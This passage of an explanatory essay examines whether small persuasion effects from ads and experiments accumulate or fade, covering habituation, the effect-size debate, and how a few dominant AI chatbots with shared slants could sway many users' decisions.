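The effect of the TV ads disappeared within a week. If that were typical, the effects of weekly ads would not accumulate. The later measurements are imprecise, with standard errors of 1.4 to 3.4 points, so an effect of a point or two could have lasted in any one campaign. Still, all four effects shrank, and none of the late contacts had a detectable effect even at first.

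Repeated attempts to influence people can also become less effective, which psychologists call habituation. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a Google study of search ads, calls it "ads blindness" when users become less likely to interact with ads, and "ads sightedness" when they become more likely to. An ordinary A/B test measures this learned response together with the immediate effect of a change. One way to separate them is to show one group more ads than another for several weeks, then show both groups the same number and see whether they still behave differently.

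The team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that people became more willing to click on ads after seeing or clicking relevant ones that led to good pages, and less willing after poor ones. After experiments of this kind, Google cut the number of search ads on phones by half. A week-long test would have favored more ads, because it would have counted the extra clicks but missed most of the decline as people learned to ignore ads.

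Habituation can greatly lower the long-run total. If the daily push in the earlier table lost 10% of its strength each time, the total would peak after two and a half weeks at about six times the first push, then fall back toward zero. Without habituation, it would climb toward 33 times the first push.

People might be slower to learn to ignore subtle changes than bad ads. They learn to ignore bad ads because they can see the ad and the disappointing page it leads to. Someone who never connects a purchase with the order of a list has less opportunity to learn. But people can also stop responding to a stimulus without deciding to, and most experiments on subtle changes are too short to measure this.

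### Do small effects matter?

Psychologists have argued about accumulation since at least 1985, when Robert Abelson used baseball to show that a tiny effect can matter. Suppose the average player gets a hit in 27% of his turns at bat, and players' true averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. For a single turn, skill then explains only

0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) = 0.3%

of the variance in whether the player gets a hit, a correlation of about 0.06. But over 500 turns, a player one standard deviation above average will get 12 or 13 extra hits.

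In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) regard a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining single events but potentially important "in the not-very-long run", provided the estimate is reliable. Götz and colleagues (2022) went further, comparing psychology to genetics, where many genes with tiny effects jointly shape a trait, and arguing that small effects can have substantial consequences across many people and over time.

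Primbs and colleagues (2022) replied that the comparison with genetics is misleading, and that anyone who calls a small effect important has to show why. Otherwise, the same argument would justify calling any effect important, whatever its size. According to Anvari and colleagues in *Not all effects are indispensable*, this was already happening. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered any arguments against it.

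The critics are right about the burden of proof, and the baseball example helps show what that proof would involve. A batter's hits count for the whole season, even if pitchers later get him out. But the effects of persuasion can fade, provoke a counter-response or stop working, so a correlation of 0.05 measured once could add up to a large long-run effect or to none.

Sales add up more like hits than opinions do. If a new button adds one purchase per 1,000 visits, the shop keeps the money from each one, so the revenue accumulates for as long as the button works, even if no visitor becomes easier to influence.

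Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them to measure the tests' combined effect directly. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* (Collis) describes using this group to study ads over nine years. A similar comparison of purchases, time spent or political opinions would be much better evidence of how large cumulative effects can get than adding up the results of short experiments.

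### One adviser for a billion people

Most of the evidence so far was gathered when people heard from many sources that pushed in different directions. AI could change that by giving a few systems a much larger share of the advice people receive. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). He also put its search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume, although OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

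If a slant in one system changed a decision for 0.1% of 1.2 billion people, it would affect 1.2 million people. That figure overstates the reach of a political slant, because only people who ask about the subject would encounter it, and few chatbot conversations are about politics.

The chatbot market is becoming less concentrated. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported in Fortune (2026). Together they still had about 70%.

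A simple calculation shows why this matters even if no company intends to influence anyone. Suppose each system has an accidental slant on some question, typically of size b, and the slants are independent. Across all users, they partly cancel, and the typical average slant is

b × √(s₁² + s₂² + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the systems' market shares. A single system would give b, and a hundred equal ones would give a tenth of b. With the shares from January 2025, and treating the remaining systems as tiny, the result is 0.71b. A year later it is 0.52b.

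Competition helps less if the systems share a slant, which is plausible because companies train them on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. If the slants had a correlation of 0.5, the later figure would be about 0.80b. Newspapers and canvassers also copy one another, but they do not give millions of people the same answer within seconds of being asked.

A large platform could also learn which users are easiest to persuade. Early in the 2016 campaign, the canvassing group Working America ran experiments to find persuadable voters, according to a 2017 policy brief by Kalla and Broockman. In one state, this targeting gained 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. The comparison was not randomized, and Kalla and Broockman warn that their few positive results near an election could be flukes. The experiments were too expensive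 for most campaigns, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could run them continuously at little cost.

### Habits and irreversible choices

An effect lasts if it changes something that sustains itself, such as the accounts a person follows on X. Habits could work the same way, since someone who opens an app every morning no longer needs the notification that started the routine. But designers cannot count on this, because most of the effects of the gym programs and retirement defaults faded.

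Fading also matters less when a choice is hard to reverse. A push toward one house or one surgeon has to last only until the person signs. A push toward a candidate has to last only until the person votes, but persuasion works worst in the last weeks of a general election, because voters have already heard from both sides. The risk is greatest in decisions that people make once, soon after consulting a single source, on a subject they know little about.

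One of Kalla and Broockman's experiments came close to this. Canvassers in North Carolina left flyers at people's doors that included an endorsement in a nonpartisan state supreme court race. Support for the endorsed candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points, although the standard error was about 4 points. Some people may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey, so the result may be a poor guide to how they voted in a booth. It would be a better guide to how someone fills in a mail ballot at home with a chatbot open.
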